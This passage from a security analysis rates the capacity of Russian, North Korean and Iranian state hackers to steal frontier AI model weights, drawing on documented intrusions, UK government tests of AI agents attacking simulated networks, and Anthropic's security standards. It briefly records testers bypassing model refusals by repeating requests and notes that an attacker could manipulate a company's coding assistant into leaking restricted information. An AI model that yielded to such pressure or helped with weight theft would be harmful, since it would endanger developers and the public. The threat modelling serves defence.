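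The stolen emails also contained passwords and keys that Microsoft and its customers had sent each other. In February, the group increased its password spraying as much as tenfold over January's already large volume. By March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had used stolen information to reach some of Microsoft's source code and internal systems. The group had also stolen correspondence between Microsoft and federal agencies. CISA's emergency directive *ED 24-02* (2024) ordered the affected agencies to work out what the messages contained and reset any exposed credentials. The cloud-computing company Hewlett Packard Enterprise disclosed that the SVR had hacked it too, according to Fortune's *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained* (2024).

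The operation as a whole was well above OC2, although the published details are too thin to show whether it reached the size of OC4. The hackers knew how to get from a test account to executives' mailboxes, and they kept up the attack for months after Microsoft had found them. Microsoft described this as a "sustained, significant commitment" of resources. The guessed password alone would suggest only OC1 or OC2. Multifactor authentication is part of RAND's benchmark for SL1, the lowest level of defence, and Microsoft says its current rules would have required it on that account.

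An attacker that breaks in by a simple method may be capable of much more sophisticated attacks. RAND notes that using a valuable software flaw risks exposing it, so a service with a stock of zero-days has good reason to try passwords first. A defender whose threat model includes Russia still has to guard against simple attacks as well as sophisticated ones, since the SVR may be able to get into an SL4 system with little effort through one forgotten account.

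This intrusion is also a documented case of a Russian service inside a company that develops AI. In January 2024, Microsoft said it had no evidence that the hackers had reached its AI systems or source code. By March, it knew they had reached some source code. Its March update doesn't mention AI systems, so the January statement is weak reassurance. But the group first sought emails about itself, which suggests ordinary counter-intelligence rather than an attempt to steal a model. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft, by Russia or anyone else.

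### Is China stronger, or just busier?

Nevo treats Russia and China alike, as countries with many groups at the OC4 level, and gives large Russian cybercrime groups as an example of OC3. Those gangs may add to what the Russian state can do. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025) notes that governments may direct criminal groups to carry out attacks for them. A gang with the Russian state's protection and intelligence would be more dangerous than one with the same money and staff working alone.

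China's clearest advantage is the size of its workforce, which mainly affects how often it can run operations. If the FBI director's implied figure of more than 175,000 hackers is roughly right, China can run many more OC4 operations at once than a country with a tenth as many. But an OC5 operation needs at most 1,000 people, so a state with 17,500 hackers could staff one too if enough of them were skilled.

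China also has a legal way to collect zero-days. According to Nevo, its *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* require any researcher or organisation with a presence in China to report the software flaws they find to the government, and set severe penalties for telling almost anyone else. Nevo says the government passes the flaws to its hacking units, and guesses that China has dozens or hundreds of zero-days as a result.

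To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose breaking into a well-defended laboratory uses up eight zero-days, one for each of the independent layers in RAND's SL5. A state with 24 suitable zero-days could try three times, and a state with 240 could try 30 times. Both can attack equally well-defended targets, but the state with the larger stock has more zero-days left for less important targets and for trying again after a failure.

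The reporting rule could raise China's ceiling in one situation, when the laboratory uses unusual software. The eight flaws have to be in products the laboratory uses, and a small stock may not include one for such software. A larger stock makes such gaps less likely. Russia has other ways to fill them, since its services can look for flaws themselves, as any large hacking organisation does. Nevo also points out that a capable attacker can learn about new flaws by hacking the channels through which researchers report them to software companies, though he doesn't say that Russia has done this.

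Known Chinese operations don't show whether China's maximum capability exceeds Russia's either. In the 2024 Salt Typhoon campaign, Chinese state-sponsored hackers compromised telecommunications companies to steal their customers' communications, according to the Congressional Research Service. Like SolarWinds, this gave a foreign state access to many people's secrets through companies they relied on. The report gives no headcount or budget for Salt Typhoon, so it can't establish that Russia couldn't match China's best work.

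### Russia's placement

We can be highly confident that Russia can mount OC4 operations. The SolarWinds hack meets the OC4 criteria even on the lowest estimate of how many people worked on it, and Nevo's description of Russia's many groups suggests that it runs operations at this level regularly. Russia may well be among the nations that manage more than 100 of them a year, but this is less certain. China probably runs more than Russia does.

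Russia can probably mount operations up to the lower part of OC5 (moderate confidence). This estimate rests largely on one operation, SolarWinds, and particularly on how long it lasted and how many people it took. If Errata Security is right about the number of people, and if much of the two years was spent waiting, SolarWinds was a very good OC4 operation, and the case for OC5 has to be inferred from what else the SVR could probably do. We should have little confidence that Russia could direct 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public at a single laboratory. There is no strong public evidence that China can mount more capable operations than Russia, so a developer that plans for OC5 operations from China should also plan for them from Russia.

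## Where North Korea and Iran fall on the RAND scale

Russia's placement depends largely on one thoroughly investigated operation. There is no equivalent for North Korea or Iran, so their placements depend on several weaker pieces of evidence. One of these is RAND's figure for North Korea's spending on hacking, around $400 million to $800 million, which RAND describes as alleged. It cites a 2015 BBC report in which a defector said that 10 to 20 percent of the military budget went on cyber operations. RAND doesn't give a period, but the figure is presumably annual because it is a share of a military budget.

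### What North Korea's budget could pay for

A yearly budget of $400 million would pay for 40 operations at the OC4 limit of $10 million each, and $800 million would pay for 80. A single operation at the OC5 limit of $1 billion would cost more than either budget.

This doesn't rule out OC5, because OC5 operations last for years. Spending $1 billion over four years would take $250 million a year, or 31 to 63 percent of the annual budget, which would be extraordinary but possible. A smaller OC5 operation, costing $50 million, would take 6 to 13 percent of a single year's budget.

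The figure of 40 to 80 OC4 operations is unreliable too, for several reasons:

- **Age.** The estimate is 11 years old and comes from one defector. North Korea's hackers have since become a large source of income. According to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026), the US government says they stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, which is 2.5 to 5 times the old budget. Much of this money goes to the country's weapons programs, so it isn't clear how much the hackers get to spend.
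- **Shared infrastructure.** The national budget has to cover training, equipment and servers, whereas RAND's $10 million covers only the operation itself. This means that the budget would pay for fewer than 40 to 80 operations. But reusing existing tools costs little, which pushes the number back up.
- **Wages.** North Korea probably pays its hackers much less than OC4's $100,000 per person. If each one cost $25,000 a year, a team of 100 would cost $2.5 million, and the budget would cover 160 to 320 teams.

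North Korea doesn't have enough hackers to staff that many teams. The same defector told the BBC that the country had about 6,000 military hackers. That is enough for 60 OC4-size teams or six OC5-size teams, with nobody left for other work. If a quarter of the hackers worked on OC4 operations, North Korea could run 15 at a time. The top cyber-capable nations in RAND's framework can run more than 100 such operations a year.

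Money is a poor guide to capability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) separates an attacker's finances, which determine what it could still acquire, from the infrastructure it already controls. The top financial tier starts at $10 million, the same as the OC4 limit, and includes both states and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose sarin program cost about $69 million in today's money.

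### The remote workers

North Korea has stationed thousands of trained software developers in China, Russia and other countries, where they use American identities to get remote jobs at American and European companies, according to Fortune (2026). The security company CrowdStrike found that this activity doubled in 2025, making it the most active type of North Korean attack the company tracks.

*North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* (Conant and Tilley, 2025), a study for the login software company Okta, covers a sample of more than 130 identities used in the scheme. By mid-2025, these identities had obtained over 6,500 first interviews at more than 5,000 companies, about half of them outside the technology sector. That is about 50 interviews per identity but only 1.3 per company, so the applicants were not concentrating on a few companies. At most 10 percent of the candidates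 got a further interview. Conant and Tilley are less sure how many were hired, but they saw evidence of some working inside several organisations.

The scheme as a whole involves thousands of people and has run for at least five years, which exceeds OC4's limits on people and time, but each company faces only one applicant with perhaps a few helpers. An application sent to whichever company is hiring fits OC2, and an applicant who gets the job becomes an OC3 insider. The North Korean state also provides some of the support that OC4 assumes, since it organises the workers and won't hand them over to foreign police.

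RAND's list of attacks includes "candidate placement", an expensive method in which a state trains people to become strong candidates for sensitive jobs, sometimes long before it chooses a target. North Korea's version pays for itself, since Conant and Tilley say the workers it places have earned the regime tens of millions of dollars, mostly in wages.

They also say that the workers have been less technically skilled than North Korea's espionage and ransomware units. But those units could use the workers' access to steal data, and there are early signs that this is happening. If 100 specialists spent a year working through one employee's account, the operation would meet OC4's criteria. The specialists would still have to get from that account to the weights, which most remote developers don't need access to.

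### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea five days later. This theft accounts for most of the 2025 total.

Bybit kept the money in a wallet that needed several people to approve each transfer, and it managed the wallet with software from another company, Safe. Investigators found that the hackers began by compromising a Safe developer's computer on 4 February. They stole the temporary credentials stored there after the developer logged in, which let them into Safe's cloud account without another multifactor check. They then altered the code of Safe's website in a way that affected only Bybit. When Bybit's staff approved what looked like a routine transfer, they gave the hackers control of the wallet.

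Only 17 days passed between the first known compromise and the theft. Even if the hackers had also spent several months preparing, the operation would fit within OC3's time limit. Neither the size of the team nor its budget is public. Investigators did not report that the hackers needed a zero-day, and nothing suggests that they relied on access built up over decades. Ten very good criminals could perhaps have done the same, although they would have had more trouble laundering $1.5 billion and avoiding prison. The Bybit theft therefore clearly meets the criteria for OC3, but the only OC4 criterion it clearly meets is state protection.

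The theft is more impressive as evidence of skill. Unlike the SolarWinds hackers, the Bybit hackers needed to get into one particular company, as a weight thief would, and they found a way in through a supplier. Bybit's defence also resembled one that RAND recommends from SL3 upwards, requiring several people to authorise sensitive access to the weights. Bybit's approvals were not independent, because everyone relied on the same compromised software.

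The comparison is limited because a cryptocurrency theft is over within minutes, whereas several terabytes of weights take longer to copy and the victim may notice. Bybit was also a success among many attempts on cryptocurrency companies, so it doesn't show how often North Korea would succeed against a target chosen in advance.

### North Korea and AI developers

Malicious code from North Korean hackers ran inside OpenAI in March 2026. The hackers had taken over the account of a developer who maintains Axios, a free library that programs use to exchange data over the web. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hackers added a backdoor to two new versions of Axios, which were available for about three hours. Google's researchers attributed the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group that is mainly interested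 in money, because the backdoor was an updated version of one the group had used before and some of the servers overlapped with those from its earlier activity.

One of OpenAI's automated processes downloaded and ran the infected library, according to the company's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). The process had access to the certificate that OpenAI uses to prove that its Mac apps are genuine. The hackers could have used it to make fake OpenAI apps look real, according to *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026) from Axios, a news site unrelated to the library. OpenAI concluded that the hackers probably hadn't obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway. The company found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or intellectual property. Its mistake was to let the process accept new versions of outside software automatically, without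 waiting to see whether anyone reported a problem.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* reports that OpenAI was one of many victims and that one of the two affected version lines alone is downloaded over 100 million times a week, so this wasn't an operation aimed at OpenAI. A Center for AI Safety newsletter lists a North Korean attack, apparently this one, among attacks on the AI industry's software infrastructure. The attack did affect the AI industry, but most programs that use Axios have nothing to do with AI. The incident shows that North Korean hackers can get code running at a leading AI developer without targeting it, although they would need to do much more to reach the weights.

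Conant and Tilley found that North Korea's remote workers have had markedly more job interviews since mid-2023 at organisations that focus on AI, including companies adding AI to existing products. They think this is probably just because AI companies have been hiring so many engineers. A worker who takes a job for the wages could still be useful to North Korean intelligence later.

Evidence that North Korea wants particular models is weaker. CraftedSignal (2026) relays a claim by the security company Recorded Future that North Korean groups are targeting models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos to help them steal cryptocurrency. But one of CraftedSignal's examples is an attack on LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to AI models, and Larsen and colleagues attribute that attack to a different group, TeamPCP. Basing a threat model on this claim would be unwise.

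AI developers are also exposed simply because they are technology companies. CrowdStrike blames North Koreans for about half of the "hands-on-keyboard" intrusions (those a person controls directly) at American technology companies, according to ARY News' *North Korean hackers behind half of US tech cyber intrusions, CrowdStrike reveals* (2026). It isn't clear whether this is half of all such intrusions or half of those by state-sponsored groups. Either way, a count of intrusions is weak evidence of how difficult they were.

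### North Korea's placement

North Korea can probably mount OC4 operations (moderate to high confidence), but almost certainly not 100 a year. It has thousands of hackers, state protection, and a record of reaching victims through their suppliers. It also has some access to zero-days. In 2024, Microsoft caught a North Korean group using one in Chromium, the code Google's Chrome browser is built on, to target cryptocurrency.

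OC3 is probably too low for North Korea, although ten experienced people might have managed any of these attacks within a few months. The International Institute for Strategic Studies considered the country's operations unsophisticated and thought it had too few skilled hackers. The Bybit attack and the Chromium zero-day make it hard to call the operations unsophisticated. The institute may still be right about the shortage of skilled hackers, and the modest skills of the remote workers fit that view, but the shortage would have to be very severe to prevent the country from assembling 100 capable people for its most important target. OC3 also leaves out the state resources that North Korea's hackers undoubtedly have.

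The argument for OC5 is that North Korea could concentrate its efforts. It seems to have enough people and money for a small OC5 operation, but whether those people have expertise years ahead of public knowledge is much less clear. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which the United States attributes to North Korea, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, but it spread using a tool leaked from the US National Security Agency. North Korea might reach the bottom of OC5 if its leaders wanted a model badly enough (low confidence).

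### Two Iranian operations

Iran's July 2022 attack on Albania's government is unusually well documented because the FBI and Microsoft both helped investigate it. According to an advisory by the FBI and CISA, the hackers had got in about 14 months earlier through a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint. Microsoft had released a fix in 2019, so the flaw was not a zero-day. For about a year, the hackers kept their access and periodically copied emails. Then they encrypted files and wiped disks, which disrupted government websites and services. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran in response.

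Microsoft identified four Iranian groups in the operation, each with a different job: getting in, stealing data, probing the network or destroying files. The total headcount isn't public, but four groups with separate jobs suggest more than OC3's ten people. The operation lasted slightly longer than OC4's limit of a year, although the hackers may have done very little for much of that time. Its budget is unknown. Getting in took much less skill, since a criminal working alone can exploit an old flaw on an unpatched server. The destruction was only partly successful, and Microsoft estimated that it affected less than 10 percent of the network. The Albania attack fits OC4 on time and state involvement, probably falls between OC3 and OC4 on people, and needed no more than OC2 skills to get in.

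In the second operation, hackers had access to the network of a critical infrastructure organisation in the Middle East from at least May 2023 to February 2025. The security company Fortinet, which described the intrusion in May 2025 without naming the organisation, blamed an Iranian state-sponsored group. The hackers logged in with stolen credentials for the organisation's VPN, the system that lets staff connect from outside. They then installed several backdoors, including some they had written themselves, and relayed their connections through a chain of machines to get past the barriers between parts of the network. Fortinet found that they were very interested in the part next to the industrial control systems, but it did not confirm any disruption there.

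When the organisation began to remove the hackers, they installed more backdoors. After it shut them out, they tried to get back in through flaws in another program and by sending phishing emails to employees. Fortinet inferred from typing mistakes and regular working hours that several people controlled the intrusion by hand. That could still be fewer than ten people, which would fit OC3, as would most of the techniques. But the operation lasted about nine months longer than OC4's time limit. This persistence is the best sign of state support, because a criminal gang would rarely spend almost two years in a network without trying to make money from it.

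The evidence for the Albanian attribution is stronger, because it has official support, while the Middle Eastern one comes from a company. The Congressional Research Service considers official American statements more authoritative than security companies' findings, partly because companies don't usually have access to classified intelligence.

### Iran's interest in foreign research

It is unclear how much attention Iran pays to AI developers, but it has stolen research on a large scale. In 2018, the US Justice Department charged nine Iranians with hacking 144 American universities and 176 in other countries, largely on behalf of the IRGC. According to the indictment, they sent phishing emails to more than 100,000 professors between 2013 and 2017, got into about 8,000 accounts, and stole over 31 terabytes of data. An indictment is only an accusation, but the Congressional Research Service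 ranks it above an ordinary official statement as a source of attribution.

The campaign is good evidence that Iran wants foreign research and will hire contractors to get it, but weak evidence that Iran could copy terabytes from a single company that was watching for such a transfer. The 31 terabytes stolen are more than the weights of a frontier model took up in 2024, but they were collected from 320 universities over several years, an average of about 100 gigabytes each. Universities also share much of this material freely with their own staff and students.

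### Iran's placement

Iran can probably mount operations in the lower part of OC4 (moderate confidence). The main evidence is the Albanian case, which involved four groups, more than a year of access and government backing. It is hard to say how often Iran could do this, because there is no estimate of its spending comparable to the one for North Korea.

The case for OC3 is stronger for Iran than for North Korea. In both operations, the hackers got in with methods ordinary criminals use, and neither operation required the skill North Korea showed against Bybit. If the four groups in Albania were small and cooperated only loosely, the attack may have been a series of OC3 efforts rather than a single OC4 one. Simple methods don't prove that a state lacks better ones. Russia got into Microsoft by guessing a password, but it also carried out the SolarWinds attack, which was far more sophisticated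 than either Iranian operation.

Iran is unlikely to reach OC5 (low confidence, because its best operations may still be secret, and those would be the most likely to change this). The case for OC5 relies heavily on the almost two years Iran spent inside one organisation, which is longer than OC4 allows. Iran is also willing to take risks. RAND cites press coverage of an attack in which Iranian hackers wiped the network of a Las Vegas casino, and a government that accepts the risk of retaliation for that might try things against an AI company that a more cautious one would not. But OC5 requires hundreds of people with expertise far ahead of the public, and neither operation shows any sign that Iran has them.

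## How AI tools for attackers change the tiers

The placements so far are based on operations that people carried out largely by hand. North Korea and Iran rank below Russia partly because they seem to have fewer highly skilled hackers. AI agents, models that can use software and work through a long task on their own, can now do some of the work of such hackers. When RAND published its feasibility scores in 2024, it warned that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially.

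Twenty people with good AI agents could count as an OC4 operation, because RAND defines OC4 as roughly comparable to 100 experienced people working for a year and doesn't require 100 people to take part. The definition could instead assume that the 100 people have agents too. The twenty would then stay below OC4, but OC4 operations would get through more defences than they did in 2024, and RAND's scores for them would be too low. A company faces the same attack either way, but it is simpler to keep the 2024 definitions and let countries move up the tiers.

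### What current models can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, times or estimates how long cybersecurity tasks take human experts, then calculates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete at least 80 percent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is growth of almost sixfold a year. Data from METR, a research non-profit, imply a similar rate for software tasks in general. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded the trend. The exact rate is uncertain because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so these tasks no longer show where its limit is.

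AISI also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and would take an expert roughly 20 hours to complete. Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. But the models began with access to the network, and nobody was defending it.

A harder test followed in December. The network in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) has stronger security controls, and its designers didn't plant a way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes the simulated victim as a company that produces sensitive commercial research, so it resembles an AI developer more than a small office would. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards,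 so ordinary customers would not get the same results, but someone who had stolen the weights and removed the safeguards might.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded with a 2026 blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. fromIT, a British IT company, reports in *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* that the centre now considers risk analyses from 2025 or earlier, which would include RAND's scores, likely to be out of date.

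These results are still a long way from a complete OC4 operation, in which a hundred people working for a year put in about 200,000 hours. That is 10,000 times as long as an expert would need to finish The Last Ones. Many agents can work at once, which makes up some of the difference, but a real company may notice them and shut them out. The tests show that agents can replace much of the time specialists spend at the keyboard, but not that they can replace the whole team.

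### Which states have these tools

Russia, Iran and North Korea can download open-weight models, so they don't need AI companies of their own. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that two Chinese open-weight models match closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the testers asked again a few times.

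If the gap stays the same, by about mid-2027 anyone will be able to download a model that can solve Zero Energy. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the latest jumps. GLM-5.2, the better of the two, stalled after about 11 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. But a full-length attempt cost only about $46, so the $100,000 that OC4 allows per person would pay for more than 2,000 attempts. A state can afford to attack many targets this way, although repeated attempts won't help much if the model gets stuck at the same step each time.

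Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a House subcommittee in June that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents to scout targets, exploit flaws, move through networks and copy data out. Those are the main technical stages of weight theft. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so he is well placed to know what developers have seen.

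His testimony lists the four countries together, so we can't tell from it whether Iran gets more out of AI than China does, or how much of the work the agents did. Even a full breakdown by country would be a poor way to rank them, because developers can report only the misuse they detect on their own services. They can't detect misuse by a group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines. A country could disappear from their disclosures because it stopped using AI or because it found a more private way to use it.

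In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), published on 22 June, the heads of the cyber agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defence within months rather than years. They said that AI lowers the barriers for attackers and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. They did not name any hostile country, but Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) linked the warning to concerns that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea may soon catch up with American AI. The statement calls on business leaders to act and contains no measurements, so it is evidence of official concern but not of any particular country's tier.

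Faster exploitation matters most for states that rely on known flaws. Iran's hackers got into the Albanian government's network about two years after Microsoft fixed the flaw they used. With AI agents, a similar team might be able to exploit a new flaw within days of its announcement, before many companies have installed the fix.

### What AI cannot readily supply

Twenty of RAND's 38 attack routes are mostly technical work, such as exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords and attacking AI systems directly. Agents can help with nearly all of these and are particularly good at finding flaws. According to Meserole, in 2025, using much weaker models than today's, researchers at Berkeley found 15 zero-days in open-source software and Google found about 20.

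The other 18 routes involve people, buildings, suppliers or intercepted signals. AI is less useful here, though rarely useless:

- An agent could help identify employees who are in debt and write to them in fluent English, but a human officer probably still has to win their trust, pay them or threaten them.
- Someone has to enter the building to plant a device or remove a disk.
- A government can intercept communications because it controls networks or has tapped them. Hackers can sometimes get the same access by breaking into telephone companies, as China's did in the Salt Typhoon campaign, and agents could help with that.
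- Access that a state has built up over decades takes decades to build. Agents can look for a new way in today, but they can't have planted a backdoor in a supplier ten years ago.

AI's effect is least clear for insider threats. AI could make up for the modest technical skills of North Korea's remote workers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that a company's own AI tools, such as coding assistants with broad access, might show restricted information to unauthorized people. An attacker who could manipulate such an assistant would have some of the benefits of an insider without recruiting anyone.

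Still, the experts in the same study consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat to research secrets. Human intelligence may matter less for weights, which nobody can pass on in conversation. But if the ranking holds even partly for weights, AI helps least with some of the most promising ways to steal them.

### Is OC4 easier to reach than OC5?

In proportional terms, the step from OC4 to OC5 doesn't require a much larger increase in labour than the step from OC3 to OC4. If "several months" in RAND's definition of OC3 means six months and "years" in its definition of OC5 means three years, an OC3 operation takes five person-years, an OC4 operation 100 and an OC5 operation 3,000. Labour therefore increases 20-fold from OC3 to OC4 and 30-fold from OC4 to OC5.

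Agents can't take over all of this labour. If people had to do a quarter of it themselves (an invented figure), an OC4 operation would need at least 25 people and an OC5 operation at least 250, however good the agents became. A criminal gang of ten would be too small for either. Iran could surely find 25 capable people, and North Korea could probably find 250 among its roughly 6,000 hackers. An operation that relied entirely on hacking might need far fewer people.

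OC5 is harder to reach because it also requires decades of prepared access and a team that is years ahead of the public state of the art, which includes publicly available models. Better public models help a weak state catch up with ordinary experts, but they also raise the standard for being ahead of everyone. To get ahead through AI, a state would need a better model than the public has. *After Mythos* points out that companies tend to use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, so a state could try to steal one. That might put it months ahead, though probably not years, and it would still lack the prepared access.

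So AI should lift a state from OC3 to OC4 more easily than from OC4 to OC5. A state that lacks specialists already has the government resources that OC4 assumes, which a criminal gang lacks and can't get from AI agents. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) supports part of this, suggesting that highly skilled groups may get less immediate value from AI than novices do, though they could do great harm with it. The forum published it in February, before the jump in AI ability that AISI measured in the spring.

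One good reason to doubt this conclusion is that AI agents might be able to find new flaws on demand. A top program's stock of zero-days is a large part of its advantage against a target with many layers of defence, and a state with such agents wouldn't need the stock. The models that solved Zero Energy did find routes that nobody had deliberately left for them. But getting through one simulated network is much easier than getting through eight independent layers, some of them hardware, so it is too early to say that AI has removed the advantage.

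### Defenders and top programs gain too

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Meserole cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which lets trusted defenders use advanced models for this, as an example. Fixing a flaw also makes any zero-day based on it useless, so states with large stockpiles of zero-days lose the most.

Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that attackers can use a new tool straight away, while defenders often have to evaluate it, get approval and coordinate with others first. Rosen and Covino also expect defenders to adapt more slowly than attackers unless the government helps. Slow adaptation is less of a problem for a leading AI developer than for a hospital or a water company, because the developer has the best models before anyone else and employs people who know how to use them.

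Better software alone isn't enough to reach the highest security levels. Nevo estimates that data centres built to SL5 would cost tens of billions of dollars, and says the United States would need years before it could protect its AI systems from hostile states, while attackers can get a better model in an afternoon. Hardware protections keep working when the attacker's software improves. For example, RAND's SL4 benchmark includes a physical limit on how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. If the limit were one megabyte per second, copying four terabytes would take 46 days, even for an attacker with perfect software. AI agents are therefore most threatening to companies that rely mainly on software for protection.

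The top programs also gain more from AI in absolute terms. China has about 29 times as many hackers as North Korea, if the rough estimates of 175,000 and 6,000 are right. If agents made every hacker five times as productive, China would still have about 29 times North Korea's capacity, but the absolute difference would be five times as large. The ratio could also grow if China had better models or more chips to run them on.

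A state that becomes able to defeat a company's security is a threat to that company even if China's capabilities have grown just as fast. The company also faces more risk if states can attack more often. If a quarter of North Korea's hackers can run 15 OC4 operations at a time with 100 people each, they could run 75 with 20 people each and AI agents doing the rest of the work.

### How the placements change

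Iran's placement changes the most. The case for placing it at OC3 rested on its hackers' simple methods and possibly small teams, and AI can supply technical skill and extra labour. This makes it more likely that Iran can mount OC4 operations, and those operations may no longer be limited to the lower part of that level (moderate confidence). Iran is still unlikely to reach OC5.

North Korea could probably already reach OC4, so AI mainly lets it run more operations at that level. AI only slightly raises its chance of reaching the bottom of OC5, because neither its workforce nor its budget was the main obstacle.

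Russia may gain more at the top of its range than Iran or North Korea. It was doubtful whether Russia could direct 1,000 people with advanced expertise at one laboratory, but AI agents could do part of their work. Russia also has more of what agents can't supply, including experienced intelligence services that recruit people. Its ceiling probably stays in the lower part of OC5, but there is less doubt that it can reach that level (moderate confidence). All three countries' changes are inferences from tests of models. A single well-documented operation in which agents did most of the work would be better evidence.

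## How AI developers' security standards treat state attackers

Iran and North Korea can probably mount OC4 operations, and Russia can probably go further, but each AI developer decides whether to plan for attacks by these states. Developers describe attackers by type, as RAND does, and don't name countries. To find out whether a developer's standard covers Iran, a reader has to compare its wording with operations like those Iran has carried out.

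### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 to set out how it limits catastrophic risks from its models. In that version, the company committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic called its levels of protection AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. They are separate from RAND's security levels, so ASL-3 doesn't mean the same thing as SL3.

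The ASL-3 Security Standard applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, which took effect on 14 May 2025, gives the fullest account of the attackers the standard was meant to stop. The company aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers included hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and the company's own employees. They also included state-sponsored programs, but only those that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques".

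Anthropic excluded state-sponsored programs that specifically target the company, for example by combining attacks in new ways or compromising an insider. It also excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks using zero-days. It reasoned that testing should confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully add to these attackers' ability to do harm.

Anthropic planned to cover state attackers later. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy has a higher threshold for models that could dramatically accelerate AI development. Those models would need at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, which would protect the weights against "state-level adversaries". Anthropic also expected to need ASL-4 for a model that could substantially help the weapons programs of "moderately resourced" states. That phrase could describe Iran or North Korea, but it refers to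 states that benefit from using the model, not those that might steal it. Anthropic had not yet worked out what ASL-4 would involve and promised more information in a future update.

Later in May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 with the release of Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the exclusion more broadly than the policy does, placing "nation-state attackers" and "advanced persistent threat (APT)-level actors" out of scope. APT is the security industry's term for skilled and patient hacking groups, most of which work for governments. The report keeps "undifferentiated" attacks by state-sponsored groups in scope. It otherwise excludes any attacker that is a state or as capable as one, whereas the policy's coverage of a state program depends on the program's methods and choice of target.

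Attackers outside a security standard's scope can still face its defences. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3, by which time 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security or in related roles. Employees who need access to the weights have to give a reason and get a second person's approval, their computers block unapproved software, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic called this limit preliminary, but said it should eventually make it very hard to copy the weights unnoticed, even for an attacker already deep in its systems.

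Even before that, in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described plans to plant fake model weights as bait, sweep its offices for listening devices, and hire people experienced in defending against APTs. A company worried only about criminals might skip these measures. So a state that targeted Anthropic in 2025 would have faced serious obstacles, though the company didn't claim they would be enough to stop it.

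### Iranian and North Korean operations under ASL-3

The exclusion of state attackers combines a test of whether the attacker chose Anthropic in particular with a test of whether it used a new chain of attacks. Version 2.2 explains "non-targeted techniques" as "not novel attack chains", which implies that targeted operations always use new methods. Some known Iranian and North Korean operations were targeted but used existing methods.

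The easiest case is a North Korean attack like the one on the Axios library, in which OpenAI was one of many victims. If Anthropic had been a victim in the same way, its ASL-3 standard would most likely have covered the attack.

An operation like the Bybit theft, in which the attackers went through a supplier to reach one chosen customer, would be out of scope because it is targeted and fairly inventive.

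Iran's methods are harder to classify. Suppose Iranian hackers try to steal Claude's weights by logging in to Anthropic's network with an employee's stolen password, much as they got into the Middle Eastern infrastructure organisation. On the more natural reading of Anthropic's standard, they are out of scope, because it excludes programs that "specifically target us" and mentions new attack chains only as an example. If a new attack chain were required for exclusion, they would be in scope.

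On this reading, ASL-3 covers a criminal gang with a stolen password but not an Iranian group with the same one. The distinction makes little difference at first, because a control that stops the gang will also stop the Iranian group. It matters more over time, because few criminals would keep attacking one network for almost two years, as the hackers in the Middle East did. A company that tests its defences against criminals might therefore be ready for Iran's methods but not for its persistence.

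AI has also weakened the assumption that only states and about ten other groups can build new attack chains. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* says that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, the company had seen the same approach in every class of attacker it investigated, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of that approach.

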